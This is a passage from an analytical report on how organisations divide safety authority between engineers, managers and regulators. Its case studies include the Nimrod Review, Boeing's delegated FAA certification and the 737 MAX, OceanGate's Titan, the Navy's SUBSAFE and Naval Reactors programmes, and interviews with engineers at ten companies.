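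Haddon-Cave made 84 recommendations, and his solution had an independent part and a hybrid part. The independent part was a single regulator for all aspects of airworthiness across the three armed services and the ministry's equipment organisation. According to *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations*, by the Military Aviation Authority (MAA) External Audit Panel, he wanted the regulator to report directly to one of the ministry's most senior civil servants. The government created the MAA in April 2010, under a three-star officer.

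The hybrid part was the duty holder, a commander who must get missions flown and is also personally responsible in law for the safety of the flying under his command. The chain of duty holders runs down from the heads of the three services. According to FlightGlobal's *UK Military Aviation Authority boss outlines safety*, the new authority issued guidance to duty holders on their legal accountability within six weeks of its formation.

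The duty holder's role differs from the hybrid role that Robert Lund held at Thiokol. Lund could switch from judging as an engineer to judging as a manager without anyone asking him later to justify the change, at least until the shuttle was lost. A duty holder knows beforehand that he will be legally responsible for the decision, which gives him a personal reason to look for danger. Dewatripont and Tirole's model suggests that a manager responsible for both sides of a question otherwise lacks such a reason. A duty holder can also weigh the risk of releasing an unsafe aircraft against the harm of grounding a safe one better than a distant official can. Grounding a military aircraft can endanger the soldiers who depend on it, and the commander is the person who knows how badly they need it.

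A commander who is legally responsible for safety still relies on engineers and contractors to tell him what might go wrong, and he could have signed a safety case like the Nimrod's in good faith. Fear of prosecution might even make him prefer collecting approvals to testing rigorously. The independent regulator is supposed to guard against this.

*Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) notes with approval that the government accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations. One of the four it rejected, according to *5 years on from Haddon-Cave* (Toy, 2014), was that the new regulator should take over releasing aircraft to service. The regulator therefore sets the rules and checks compliance, but somebody else decides whether an aircraft type may enter service. This may have an advantage, because a regulator that had released an aircraft itself might be reluctant to find fault with it later. It also leaves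 one of the most important safety decisions outside the independent body that Haddon-Cave designed to make it.

### Boeing employees who act for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, must approve the design of each type of airliner and certify every finished aircraft, but it is far too small to do all this work itself. *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing, reports that the FAA has roughly 400 certification engineers, while Boeing has more than 40,000 engineers. Congress has allowed the government to delegate such work since the 1920s. A 2005 rule allows a whole company to receive an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which Boeing has held since 2009.

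About 1,000 Boeing employees, known as unit members, approve designs, witness tests and inspect parts for the FAA. When they do this work they are legally distinct from Boeing and must act independently of it, and the company must give them enough authority and protect them from interference. Their authority comes from outside the product line, but Boeing pays them and their careers depend on people inside the company, so they meet only some of the conditions for an independent role. According to Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing’s Delegated Workforce*, the delegated share of an airliner project routinely exceeds 90 per cent.

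The arrangement was tested when two 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, false readings from a single sensor triggered MCAS, flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the nose down. Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated and reported in 2020.

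They found that in 2016 a unit member had raised concerns inside Boeing about faulty sensor data and repeated activation of MCAS, which were central to both crashes. His colleagues dismissed some of these concerns and did not thoroughly investigate others. Although he represented the FAA, he did not pass the concerns on to it, so Boeing's product line did not have to overrule him. The FAA first received a full explanation of how MCAS worked in January 2019, three months after the first crash.

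Boeing also had test data showing that one of its pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated in a simulator, a delay he considered catastrophic. Federal guidelines assume a response within four seconds. Boeing did not share the test result and was not required to. A draft FAA review in early 2019 concluded that what Boeing told the agency about MCAS complied with regulations. As with the shuttle's waivers, people could follow the rules without decision-makers learning of the danger.

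Some of the overrides happened inside the FAA. Career FAA officials described cases in which the agency's specialists judged a Boeing design potentially unsafe and in breach of the regulations, and FAA managers then sided with Boeing. An outside regulator holds the strongest kind of veto, but its managers may also worry about an applicant's schedule. Putting the veto outside the company therefore reduces the problem of managerial override but also moves some of it to the regulator.

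Managers can also raise safety concerns. In the summer of 2018, Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that assembled the 737 MAX, warned the head of the 737 programme that exhausted staff and late parts were causing mistakes. He advised stopping the production line, but Boeing did not slow it. After the first crash, Pierson, by then retired, wrote to the chief executive and to every member of the board. A company lawyer spoke to him, but the board never replied, and the second aircraft crashed three weeks after he wrote to the board. The committee's staff found no evidence that production faults contributed to either accident, but a procedure for raising concerns with the board is of little use if nobody there has to respond.

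### Surveys of undue pressure

Boeing and the FAA have both asked unit members about pressure, so this is one of the few cases with figures from before and after a reform. The table combines figures from the House Committee's staff, Aviation Week, Aviación al Día's *FAA probing whether Boeing employees being pressured* (2021) and Boeing's *2025 Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2025).

| Year | Who asked | Who answered | Share reporting pressure, interference or a lack of independence |
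|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Boeing | More than 520 people | 39% |
| 2019 | Boeing | 60% of about 1,000 | 40.1% |
| 2021 | FAA | 32 people | 11 people, or about a third |
| 2022 | Outside firm hired by Boeing | 71% of about 1,000 | 13.9% |
| 2023 | Outside firm hired by Boeing | – | 12.1% |
| 2024 | Outside firm hired by Boeing | 67% of more than 900 | 8.9% |

The steep fall between 2019 and 2022 is the least reliable part of this series. Boeing ran the earlier surveys itself, but an outside firm worked with the FAA on new questions for the 2022 survey. Aviation Week advises caution in comparing the results. The new wording could account for much of the difference.

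The FAA's figure for 2021 is also weak, because the agency interviewed only 32 of about 1,400 people involved in the programme. Newspapers reported that 35 per cent of those surveyed had raised conflicts of interest or a lack of independence. Even if the agency chose them at random, the true share could have been anywhere from about a fifth to a half. Levin reports in *Boeing employees’ safety independence is under scrutiny by FAA* that the agency, in its letter to Boeing, nonetheless treated the answers as grounds for a wider review. In the same year, Boeing agreed to pay $6.6 million in penalties for safety violations that included undue pressure on unit members.

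The decline from 13.9 to 8.9 per cent between 2022 and 2024 is better evidence, because an outside firm ran the survey each time and so many people answered that the drop is unlikely to be chance. Boeing reports that the improvement continued in 2025. However, about a third of the unit members did not respond in 2024, and those who feared retaliation may have been the least likely to answer. If 30 per cent of the non-respondents had met interference, the figure for all unit members in 2024 would be about 16 per cent instead of 8.9.

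Fear of retaliation may matter more than interference, since it can keep people silent before anyone needs to interfere. In 2022, 24.1 per cent of respondents expressed some concern about retaliation for reporting interference, compared with 13.9 per cent who had encountered interference. The share concerned about retaliation had been 37.1 per cent in 2019.

### New reporting lines and an expert panel

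In 2019, on the advice of a board committee, Boeing moved all its engineers into a single function that reports to the chief engineer, who reports to the chief executive. A new safety organisation reported to both the chief engineer and a safety committee of the board. In 2021, Boeing separated the administration of the ODA from the design engineers and business units, and in 2022 it appointed an ombudsperson whom ODA unit members could consult in confidence.

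Congress added outside protection in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020, which requires the FAA to assign expert advisers to unit members at the largest manufacturers. Boeing's head of the programme told Aviation Week that each of its unit members now had at least one direct contact at the agency. The employee who worried about MCAS in 2016 could have raised his concern with such a contact, but only if he chose to.

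The law also created an expert panel, which spent a year examining Boeing, interviewed more than 250 people and read over 4,000 pages of company documents. The panel published 27 findings and 53 recommendations in February 2024 in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*. It found that the reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation, but that some remained, particularly in decisions about salaries and furloughs.

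Some of the change had not taken effect in practice. Engineers told the panel that they hardly ever dealt with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones, and the company's written procedures still described the old structure. An engineer's company supervisor, who influenced his pay and career, also took part in the annual audit of his work for the FAA. Managers could end up investigating safety reports from their own chain of command. Many employees doubted that the company's reporting system was anonymous and preferred to tell their managers about concerns, but the panel could not confirm that anyone tracked and resolved those concerns.

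The executives' pay gave them only a small reason to object to any of this. Product safety accounted for about 4 per cent of their annual bonus for 2022. Safety training was also a condition of their long-term awards.

The panel also found an unexpected drawback to independence. Unit members and other engineers had become hesitant to discuss compliance with one another, because a heated technical argument could look like interference. A unit member who avoids such arguments is better protected from pressure but learns less about the design. The panel recommended making clear that unit members can mentor colleagues and help them develop evidence without giving up their own independence. Experienced people were also leaving, and engineers at sites far from the main factories felt isolated.

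In the most troubling finding, FAA staff described cases in which FAA managers had made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the agency's oversight team and Boeing's unit members, without consulting either. The House Committee's staff had reported similar overrides four years earlier. Engineers who are independent of their company's product managers can still be overruled by a regulatory official who has negotiated with the company.

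When the panel asked Boeing for measures of its reforms' effect, the company produced none, and the panel concluded that Boeing was not actively monitoring the reforms. The surveys are a useful record of how unit members experience pressure, but they do not measure whether members now stop more unsafe designs.

The FAA agreed with all 53 recommendations (FAA, *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)*, 2024). By the time of Boeing's 2025 report, its unit members had spent a full year reporting to engineering leaders with long certification experience. Boeing had also stopped assigning safety reports to the direct manager of the person who filed them. Employees filed more than three times as many of these reports in 2024 as in 2023, which might reflect more trust or more problems. A panel blew out of a 737 in flight in January 2024, which would also have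 given employees a reason to look harder.

### Who signs for a finished aircraft

The FAA had meanwhile taken back Boeing's separate power to certify that each finished aircraft matches its approved design and is safe to operate. It stopped Boeing from issuing these certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787, a larger airliner, in 2022, after production defects. View from the Wing reports that FAA officials tried to return the power in 2023. The Transportation Department's inspector general later faulted them for acting without objective criteria and for relying on only three inspections for the 787.

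In the next, more careful attempt, Boeing and the FAA issued the certificates in alternating weeks from September 2025. After eight months, the agency concluded that production quality findings were comparable whichever of them was signing, and in July 2026 it let Boeing resume issuing all the certificates (FAA, 2026). The FAA continues to inspect and audit the factories. It had renewed Boeing's wider authorisation in May 2025, for three years instead of the usual five.

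This was a good comparison of the manufacturer's employees with the regulator's officials, because both checked the same models from the same production lines over the same months. If Boeing's staff had been much more lenient, they would probably have recorded fewer faults. The comparison showed nothing like the leniency of the plants' own auditors in Gujarat.

Boeing's staff knew, however, that the FAA was comparing them with its own inspectors and that the company would regain a valuable power if they did well. The result therefore supports delegation under close supervision and may not hold if that supervision weakens. It also concerns only whether Boeing builds its aircraft to the approved design. The fault in MCAS was part of that design, so an inspector at the end of the production line could have certified both aircraft that crashed.

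### One man at OceanGate

OceanGate, a small American company, took paying passengers to the wreck of the *Titanic* in a submersible called *Titan*. On 18 June 2023, *Titan* imploded on the way down, killing all five people aboard, including Stockton Rush, the chief executive, who was piloting it.

Rush led OceanGate, shaped *Titan*'s design and decided when to dive, roles that larger companies divide. *Titan* had a system to warn in real time of impending hull failure, and The Jerusalem Post, summarising the US Coast Guard's findings, reported that Rush had set all its alert thresholds himself. It had no audible alarm because he was completely opposed to one. The person who wanted to complete the dive therefore also decided which readings counted as warnings.

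David Lochridge, the director of marine operations, told Rush that *Titan* was not safe, and testified that Rush then fired him. Other former employees told the investigators that the company put profit before safety and silenced its critics, according to Michigan Public (2025). The investigators documented repeated cases of the company dismissing or threatening staff who questioned safety. Firing an objector is a crude form of override that removes one warning and discourages other staff from raising their own.

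The Coast Guard's 335-page report, published in August 2025, names Rush as a major reason for the disaster (Deliso, *Titan submersible implosion final report critical of CEO's inadequate oversight*, 2025). The investigators listed the inadequate design, certification, maintenance and inspection of *Titan* among the main contributing factors. Their 17 recommendations aim to strengthen government oversight of submersibles, improve coordination between federal agencies and reduce gaps in international rules (U.S. Coast Guard, *Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible*, 2025). The emphasis on government oversight makes sense for a company like OceanGate, because Rush could have dismissed a safety officer whatever the officer's job description said.

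OceanGate is an extreme case and a poor guide to ordinary engineer-managers, most of whom have superiors and colleagues who can contradict them. But it weakens one argument for hybrid roles, that people decide carefully when they bear the consequences themselves. Rush risked his life on his own judgement. Personal responsibility can make a manager more careful about dangers he believes in, but it will not convince him of one he has already dismissed. A British duty holder differs from Rush mainly in having an independent regulator and a chain of command above him.

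### Mechanisms without rates

Investigators can obtain emails, test results and sworn testimony that no outside researcher would see. They can therefore trace how a warning failed to reach the person who could have acted on it, as when questions about MCAS went no further than Boeing. Other organisations can then look for the same weakness before they have an accident, for example by checking whether a project's manager also decides the pay of the engineers who approve it.

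The inquiries also reach similar conclusions, which strengthens the case, but by less than it might seem, because investigators borrow from one another. Nancy Leveson, whose group simulated NASA's safety authority, sat on Baker's panel at BP, and Monteiro and colleagues rely on the Columbia board for part of their argument. The inquiries may therefore share mistakes as well as insights.

The inquiries do not always have the independence they recommend to others. BP paid for Baker's panel. The Nimrod Review had no statutory powers, sat on Ministry of Defence premises and used some staff on loan from the ministry. Pennington, in *Normalisation of Deviance*, nevertheless thought that its conclusions and its naming of individuals left no doubt about its independence. The members of the FAA's expert panel signed a confidentiality agreement with Boeing, and some of the employees they interviewed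 said the company's lawyers had briefed them beforehand.

An inquiry cannot establish how often a structure fails, because inquiries are held only after a failure. Suppose 90 of 100 companies doing hazardous work put their engineers under local managers, the other 10 have an independent sign-off, and every company has the same 10 per cent chance of a disaster over 20 years. On average, there will be nine disasters under local managers and one under independent sign-off. The structure makes no difference in this example, but someone who read all ten reports might well blame the local managers. To tell whether structure matters, investigators would also need to count the companies with each structure that had no disaster, and they rarely examine those.

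Hindsight causes a similar problem within a single company. The House Committee's staff knew which software had brought down the 737 MAX, so the questions about it from 2016 stood out among an estimated 600,000 pages of records. Boeing's engineers had presumably raised many other concerns about the aircraft that their colleagues set aside, perhaps correctly. Without a count of those concerns, nobody can say whether the colleagues were unusually dismissive or were wrong once about something very important. The alternating weeks at Boeing's factories came closer to measuring a rate than any of these inquiries, because the inspectors recorded what they found on aircraft that had not crashed.

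## How the US submarine and nuclear power programmes divide authority

The Columbia board cited two US Navy programmes as models for NASA. Both have done dangerous work for decades with very few losses. SUBSAFE, which protects submarines against flooding, divides the safety decision among three offices. Naval Reactors, which is responsible for the Navy's nuclear power plants, puts safety, cost and schedule under a single admiral.

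### Why the Navy created SUBSAFE

On 10 April 1963, the nuclear submarine USS *Thresher* sank during a deep test dive off the north-eastern United States, killing all 129 people aboard. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan, later responsible for SUBSAFE's technical requirements, gave Congress the Navy's best reconstruction in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003). A pipe joint probably failed and let seawater into the engine room. Spray short-circuited electrical equipment, which shut down the reactor. When the crew tried to surface by blowing the water out of the ballast tanks, ice blocked the air pipes.

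The submarine *Thresher* had about 3,000 silver-brazed joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last shipyard stay, inspectors tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, on the understanding that the tests must not delay the ship. They found 14 per cent substandard, which implies more than 400 bad joints overall, but the submarine went to sea anyway. Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, reports that the investigators asked what reasoning could have justified this. They also found that records of work on it were incomplete or missing.

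The Navy set up SUBSAFE 54 days after the loss of USS Thresher. The programme aims only to keep the sea out of the submarine and to make sure the crew can recover from flooding. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor.

### Three offices and one certificate

Programme managers, who form the product line, are responsible for the cost, schedule and quality of the submarines. They can choose only among designs that a separate technical authority has found acceptable. That authority belongs to the engineering directorate of Naval Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA), the organisation that designs, buys and maintains the Navy's ships. The directorate delegates some of its authority to named experts with formal warrants, as NASA did after the loss of *Columbia*. A third office, for submarine safety and quality assurance, audits everyone who does SUBSAFE work. According to Leveson, its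 engineers can challenge both the programme managers and the technical authority.

Before sea trials, the programme manager presents a certifying official with the evidence that the submarine meets the requirements. Representatives of the technical authority and the compliance office must attend and agree, and either can stop the process until the problem is resolved. The official must also discuss any dissenting opinions.

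The executive in charge of submarine construction, to whom the programme managers report, certifies new submarines. SUBSAFE therefore leaves release authority inside the product line, but two other offices can veto a release. Unlike an arrangement in which a safety office decides, this keeps the person who signs responsible for both delivery and safety.

The compliance office is less independent than its powers suggest. After a major overhaul, the submarine is certified by the head of the undersea warfare directorate, who oversees both the compliance office and the programme managers for submarines in service. NASA (2002), which studied SUBSAFE shortly before the loss of *Columbia*, judged that the office still kept its independence. The separation is clearer for new submarines, because the construction programme and the compliance office report through different chains that meet only at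 the Secretary of the Navy.

If a programme and the technical authority cannot agree about a new submarine, the dispute goes to the Assistant Secretary of the Navy for research, development and acquisition, who is also the construction executive's superior. A dispute about a submarine that has been overhauled goes to the commander of NAVSEA. Like NASA's Administrator, both officials must consider delivery as well as safety. A follow-up study, NASA (2003), found that the offices settle the vast majority of issues without referring them to these officials.

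### What happens to a weld that fails its specification

Suppose a shipyard building a submarine finds that a weld in a seawater pipe is thinner than the specification allows. The technical authority lets the Navy's supervisors at the yard approve some small departures from the specification, within written limits. If this one exceeds those limits, a formal waiver request must go to NAVSEA's engineering directorate. The programme manager cannot grant the waiver, even if the submarine is behind schedule.

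The warrant holder responsible for that kind of equipment assesses the risk and discusses it with the programme manager and the compliance office. If he refuses the waiver, the yard must repair the weld. If he approves it, the waiver goes into the submarine's permanent records, along with the inspection forms and the signatures of the people who did the work.

Auditors from the compliance office then examine a sample of those records and of the installed equipment, usually four to six weeks before the crew first runs the ship on its own at the dockside. They record anything that does not meet the requirements, and NAVSEA must be satisfied about some of these findings before the dockside exercise can start. The programme manager then presents the whole package for certification. After successful sea trials, a second review decides whether the submarine may operate without restrictions.

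The controls continue once the submarine is in service. Anyone who opens the pipe must record the work and sign for it. The Navy also inspects critical parts at fixed intervals and can bar the submarine from submerging if an inspection is overdue, unless NAVSEA approves a waiver.

The programme accepts only what it calls objective quality evidence, meaning facts that someone can verify from measurements, observations or tests. If the inspection record for a weld is missing, the Navy has no basis for certification, even if the weld is perfect. An engineer therefore never has to prove that the submarine will flood, whereas Thiokol's engineers felt they had to prove that the booster would fail. The rule must cause some needless delays, since a yard may have to redo good work because someone lost a form.

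The Navy can refuse most waivers because of how it writes requirements. According to NASA's 2003 study, it sets the minimum that is necessary for safety and that its builders can achieve. The shuttle programme's requirements were closer to goals, and everyone expected some parts not to meet them. Moving the power to waive these requirements to an independent office, without rewriting them, would have given that office thousands of exceptions to review.

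### The loss record and its possible causes

Between 1915 and 1963, the US lost 16 submarines outside combat by Sullivan's count and 15 by Leveson's, or about one every three years. Orzalli, a former chairman of the SUBSAFE oversight committee, reports that the Navy lost no SUBSAFE-certified submarine in the programme's first 50 years.

USS *Scorpion*, which was not SUBSAFE-certified, sank in May 1968 with 99 people aboard. Leveson recounts that the Chief of Naval Operations had allowed a shortened overhaul and postponed the SUBSAFE inspections to get her back to sea sooner. In effect, he had overridden the programme. But a later study of the wreckage suggested that one of *Scorpion*'s own torpedoes exploded, and Sullivan says the evidence points to a cause that SUBSAFE would not have addressed. Her loss is therefore weak evidence of what happens when the Navy skips certification.

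The improvement after 1963 is very unlikely to be luck, although it looks smaller against the fairer baseline of the years between the end of the Second World War and 1963. Leveson's list includes only three losses in that period, counting *Thresher*, or about one every six years. At that rate, the Navy would have expected to lose about eight submarines over the next 50 years, and the chance of losing no more than one would have been well under 1 per cent.

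The separation of powers is only one possible cause. The investigation of *Thresher* also led to better equipment, such as levers that let the crew close seawater valves from a central panel. SUBSAFE's narrow scope also helps, because the Navy can insist on very strict rules for a limited set of parts. The Navy is also the only customer, so a contractor that dislikes the rules cannot sell its submarines to someone else. NASA's 2002 study describes the programme as relatively immune to budget pressure because an uncertified submarine cannot sail.

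That immunity did not protect the engineers' jobs. In the 1990s, submarine production fell from five a year to one every two years, and by 1998 NAVSEA was losing about 750 engineers a year. It then hired about 1,000, for a net gain of 300 by 2002. Sullivan still told Congress he was worried about having enough people to oversee construction and maintenance.

A more specific reason for caution is that SUBSAFE lost no certified submarine in its first 22 years, before its compliance office became an independent organisation in September 1985. The office's early audits found discrepancies, and other incidents raised doubts about the quality of the work. Senior engineers then carried out a review and found that people had become complacent and begun to treat standards as goals, much as NASA did.

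Two decades without a loss had thus hidden a decline that auditors could detect. Until 1986 they had examined individual ships but not the organisations that built and maintained them. The Navy then began auditing every level, including headquarters, every two years. A typical team has 20 to 30 members, about 80 per cent of them from other SUBSAFE facilities. Members from other facilities know where problems are likely to be, but they may share the assumptions of the people they are checking.

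Training may also account for part of the record. Everyone at headquarters who works on SUBSAFE, from apprentices to admirals, watches a film about *Thresher* every year and hears a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing. A company that copied the three offices could still lack this yearly reminder of a disaster.

In January 2005, USS *San Francisco* hit an underwater mountain head-on. One sailor died, but the pressure hull held, the emergency system for blowing the ballast tanks worked, and the submarine returned to port under her own power. The accident is better evidence about SUBSAFE than another year without one would have been, because it tested the equipment the programme covers. It shows that the hardware was sound, but not which part of the programme was responsible.

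### Naval Reactors and the small safety section

Admiral Hyman Rickover founded Naval Reactors in 1948 and ran it for almost 34 years. By 2003 it was responsible for 103 reactors, and the Navy had operated reactors for a combined total of more than 5,400 years without a reactor accident. The director is a four-star admiral who serves for eight years and holds posts in both the Navy and the Department of Energy. He is responsible for the design, cost, operation and safety of every plant.

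In *Statement of Admiral F. L. "Skip" Bowman*, Bowman described to Congress an approach to safety quite unlike SUBSAFE's three offices. As director, he wanted safety to be "mainstreamed", with everyone responsible for it, rather than left to a separate department that tried to impose its oversight on the others. He had once startled a meeting of equal-opportunity specialists by saying he planned to put them out of their jobs, because a good organisation should not need specialists to remind its managers to do what is right.

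He did keep a small section for reactor safety analysis. It maintains the computer models, keeps up with practice at civilian reactors and remembers past problems. Bowman also described it as a last check that the organisation was not "normalizing" threats to safety, which is Vaughan's concern. The head of the section manages no reactor system, so he feels less pressure to trade safety against cost. But the section has no special veto, and NASA's 2003 study calls it one of many equals.

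| | SUBSAFE | Naval Reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Who manages cost and schedule | Programme managers | Project officers under the director |
| Who controls technical requirements | An engineering directorate outside the programmes | Technical sections under the director |
| What the separate safety staff can do | Stop certification | Review, advise and dissent like any other section |
| Who settles a dispute | An official above both sides | The director |

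NASA's investigators concluded that Naval Reactors was organised more like the space shuttle programme than like SUBSAFE. In Naval Reactors and the shuttle programme, engineers shared a line of authority with the people managing cost and schedule. Naval Reactors had less trouble than would be expected if separating the two groups were essential.

The Navy's nuclear propulsion programme works very differently from the shuttle programme. An engineer who wants to change anything writes a formal letter, and colleagues from every affected section must agree to it in writing. Each must be satisfied with the whole change, not only the part in their own speciality. The director receives a copy on pink paper when the engineer first writes the letter, and can put it on hold. Anyone who still disagrees writes a dissent, and the director hears both sides before deciding. Under this system, the debate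 over *Challenger*'s O-rings would almost certainly have reached the top level.

The two laboratories that design the reactors must also make recommendations without first finding out what headquarters wants to hear. When one laboratory leads a design, the other reviews it. The companies that run the laboratories receive a fixed fee with no bonuses, so they earn nothing extra by finishing early. These rules provide several of the benefits of an independent role without a large safety office. Outside reviewers play a smaller part, with the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian reactors, reviewing new naval designs.

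Bowman told Congress that his staff first establish which solutions are technically acceptable and only then consider cost and schedule. SUBSAFE follows the same order but gives the two steps to different offices. At Naval Reactors, one admiral controls both steps, so the order depends more on his character and knowledge. The law requires the director to have a technical background in naval nuclear propulsion. He serves an eight-year term, so he will probably still be in charge when the results of his early decisions appear. Bowman's section heads averaged more than 25 years in the programme.

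Leveson is sceptical of making everyone responsible for safety. The American ballistic missile programme of the 1950s tried this, she notes, and had many accidents and near misses, especially at the interfaces between subsystems. She argues that someone must have the specific task of checking what a system should not do. Naval Reactors avoids part of this problem by assigning each issue to a named engineer, who may remain responsible for the same equipment for years. Rickover insisted that if nobody could point to the responsible person when something went wrong, nobody had ever really been responsible. Leveson also warns against isolating safety staff from design decisions, which makes her position closer to Bowman's than it first appears.

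The safety record of Naval Reactors is impressive, but it does not show that the programme's structure would work elsewhere. If accidents happened on average once in every 1,800 years of reactor operation, there would still be a 5 per cent chance of completing 5,400 years without one. Naval reactors also have large safety margins and usually give their operators time to respond, while a failure on a shuttle could destroy it in seconds. In a letter praising the programme, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2002) quoted government auditors who credited its focused mission, strong leadership and clear lines of authority. A company with several products and a new chief executive every few years would struggle to copy these qualities.

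Naval Reactors is therefore evidence against the claim that safety always requires a separate chain of command. It supports the hybrid role only when the manager understands the technology, hears every dissent and stays long enough to face the consequences of their decisions. Lund, at Thiokol, met the first two conditions, but his superior could still tell him to decide as a manager rather than as an engineer. The director of Naval Reactors has no superior inside the programme who could do so.

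### The engineer on shift at civilian reactors

Civilian nuclear power allows a closer comparison of the two kinds of role, because American plants could use either for the same job. During the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, operators misread the state of the reactor and cut back its emergency cooling water. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission then required plants to provide a shift technical advisor, someone with a technical degree or equivalent education and training in how the plant behaves in an accident. The advisor helped the shift supervisor understand what was happening but did not work the controls.

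The adviser had no veto. The commission hoped that a person free of operating duties would notice what a busy crew had missed. It also thought plants might no longer need the post once they had better-qualified supervisors and better control rooms.

In October 1985, the commission issued a policy statement that let plants either keep a separate advisor or give the work to a senior operator already on the shift, provided that he had the necessary education and training. The commission preferred the combined role and hoped that the shift supervisor would eventually fill it. It told plants that kept a separate advisor to involve him in the shift's work, for example by having him read the logs and attend handovers.

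That instruction points to a weakness of the separate post. An engineer who arrives after the alarm must ask the crew what has happened, so he starts with their interpretation, which may be wrong. A senior operator already knows the state of the plant, and the crew are used to following his instructions. But if he misreads the accident, nobody else has the job of correcting him. He must also direct the response when he most needs time to think.

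The plants' standard technical specifications, which set operating conditions, later required engineering advice on each shift and referred to the 1985 policy for the adviser's qualifications, so both arrangements remained available. Comparing the safety records of plants that chose differently would not settle which arrangement was better because, as with the banks and hospitals, well-run companies might prefer one of them. The choice also has more to do with expertise and attention than with managerial override. Neither kind of adviser had the authority, from that role alone, to stop the plant against management's wishes.

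### How much independence a safety standard requires

In the examples so far, a role is either independent of delivery or combined with it, but IEC 61508 recognises several degrees of independence. This international standard covers electronic safety systems, such as a controller that shuts down a chemical plant when the pressure rises too high. It requires someone independent to assess whether the system is safe enough, and the assessor must be more independent when people rely more heavily on the system.

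The standard ranks safety functions by four safety integrity levels. For a system that acts only occasionally, each level corresponds to a range of probabilities that the system will fail when needed.

| Safety integrity level | Chance of failure when needed | Minimum independence of the assessor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | Another person |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | Another person, or another department in harder cases |
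| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Another department, or another organisation in harder cases |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | Another organisation |

The harder cases are those where the company has little experience of similar designs, or where the design or technology is unusually new or complex. Reserving outside assessment for these cases fits Aghion and Tirole's argument for delegating more when the work is new. It also limits the cost, because a company need not hire outsiders to assess every simple device.

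The assessor can recommend accepting the system, accepting it with conditions or rejecting it. The standard requires that a separate person acting as assessor not be directly responsible for the work being assessed, and that a separate organisation acting as assessor have its own management and resources. These rules would prevent a project manager from assessing his own system, but they do not stop a manufacturer from choosing and paying the outside firm that assesses its product. Gujarat's factories obtained such favourable audits in this way.

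## Interviews and fieldwork inside engineering companies

Most disagreements between engineers and managers end without an accident or an inquiry, so researchers have to interview people inside companies to learn how they are usually settled. In *Thinking Like an Engineer*, the philosopher Davis (1998) reports a study that began as a response to the loss of *Challenger*. His research group noticed that nearly everything written about such disputes came from scandals, since nothing newsworthy happens when a manager rightly overrules an engineer.

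### Davis's interviews at ten companies

The group interviewed 60 engineers and managers at nine manufacturers and one construction company, mostly around Chicago. The smallest company employed four engineers and the largest more than ten thousand. Each interview lasted about 90 minutes and took place in private, without a tape recorder.

Almost every manager the researchers met had once been an engineer, so the study is largely about people in hybrid roles. The researchers had expected engineers to supply facts and then defer to managers trained in business, but they had to search for a company where some managers had not been engineers. At the one company with non-engineers in charge, an engineer complained that he had to explain things to his manager in baby talk and that the manager then passed them on incorrectly.

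Davis sorted the ten companies by what mattered most to them once a product was safe. Four "engineer-oriented" companies cared most about quality and would turn away a customer who wanted to use a product beyond its ratings. Six "customer-oriented" companies cared most about what the customer wanted or would accept. He added a "finance-oriented" type, in which profit or output came first, but none of the ten fitted it. He knew of it only from people's memories of other employers or earlier years. One manager recalled a request to adjust test results slightly so that a product would appear to meet its specification.

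### How they reached agreement

Several interviewees first said that managers made the decisions, but then described managers seeking engineers' agreement. If an engineer's recommendation cost too much or took too long, the manager explained the objection and tried to persuade him or find a compromise. One engineer said that if his boss rejected a recommendation without convincing him, they tested it.

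Davis thinks this worked because both sides shared three assumptions. They regarded technical disagreements as disagreements about facts. They took disagreement among competent people with the same information as a sign that they did not yet know enough. They preferred a delay to a bad decision, except in an emergency. This last assumption puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead, and would have delayed the Challenger launch if it had been applied the night before.

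In customer-oriented companies, managers had more reason to overrule engineers and did so over quality. Yet many engineers there said they should have the last word on safety, and managers agreed. One manager thought it acceptable to overrule an engineer on a business issue, but not on safety or exposure to dangerous materials. An engineer who complained that his company sacrificed quality to ship products stressed that he had never felt it was sacrificing safety.

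Davis's interviews in Chicago are the best evidence that hybrid managers can respect technical judgement even when engineers have no formal veto. They suggest that managers at these companies seldom overrode engineers on safety, but they record attitudes and memories, not a count of decisions. Managers who say they defer to engineers can also change their position under pressure. At Thiokol, Joe Kilminster backed his engineers, then signed the launch recommendation the same evening. If Davis had interviewed him a month before, he would probably have sounded much like the Chicago managers.

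The selection of companies and interviewees also favours a reassuring result. The group approached only companies where one of its members had a contact, and each company chose which employees to offer for interview. Davis accepts that this may have produced a sample of "good companies". He had expected any company with a bad conscience to refuse, but all ten agreed to take part. Some made fairly harmless products, such as electronics, and a company can more easily give engineers the last word on safety when doing so rarely means losing a big contract.

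The interviews uncovered one override whose outcome people could check. A maker of pleasure-boat engines asked an engineer-oriented company for a cheap part that would outlast the engine in normal use but wear out quickly at sustained full power. The engineer in charge advised against making it. His superior went ahead, reasoning that a failure would endanger nobody and that pleasure boats never run at full power for long, but he made the customer accept legal responsibility in writing. A few years later, a new owner of the engine business put the engine in towboats, and the part failed after a few hundred hours.

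Nobody was hurt and the company was not liable, but its name was on the part. Managers and engineers in several departments told the interviewers this story as a warning. Staff who remember bad overrides in this way can learn from them without an accident. They presumably remember the good ones less well, so they may overestimate how often engineers are right.

### Dissent routes that engineers seldom used

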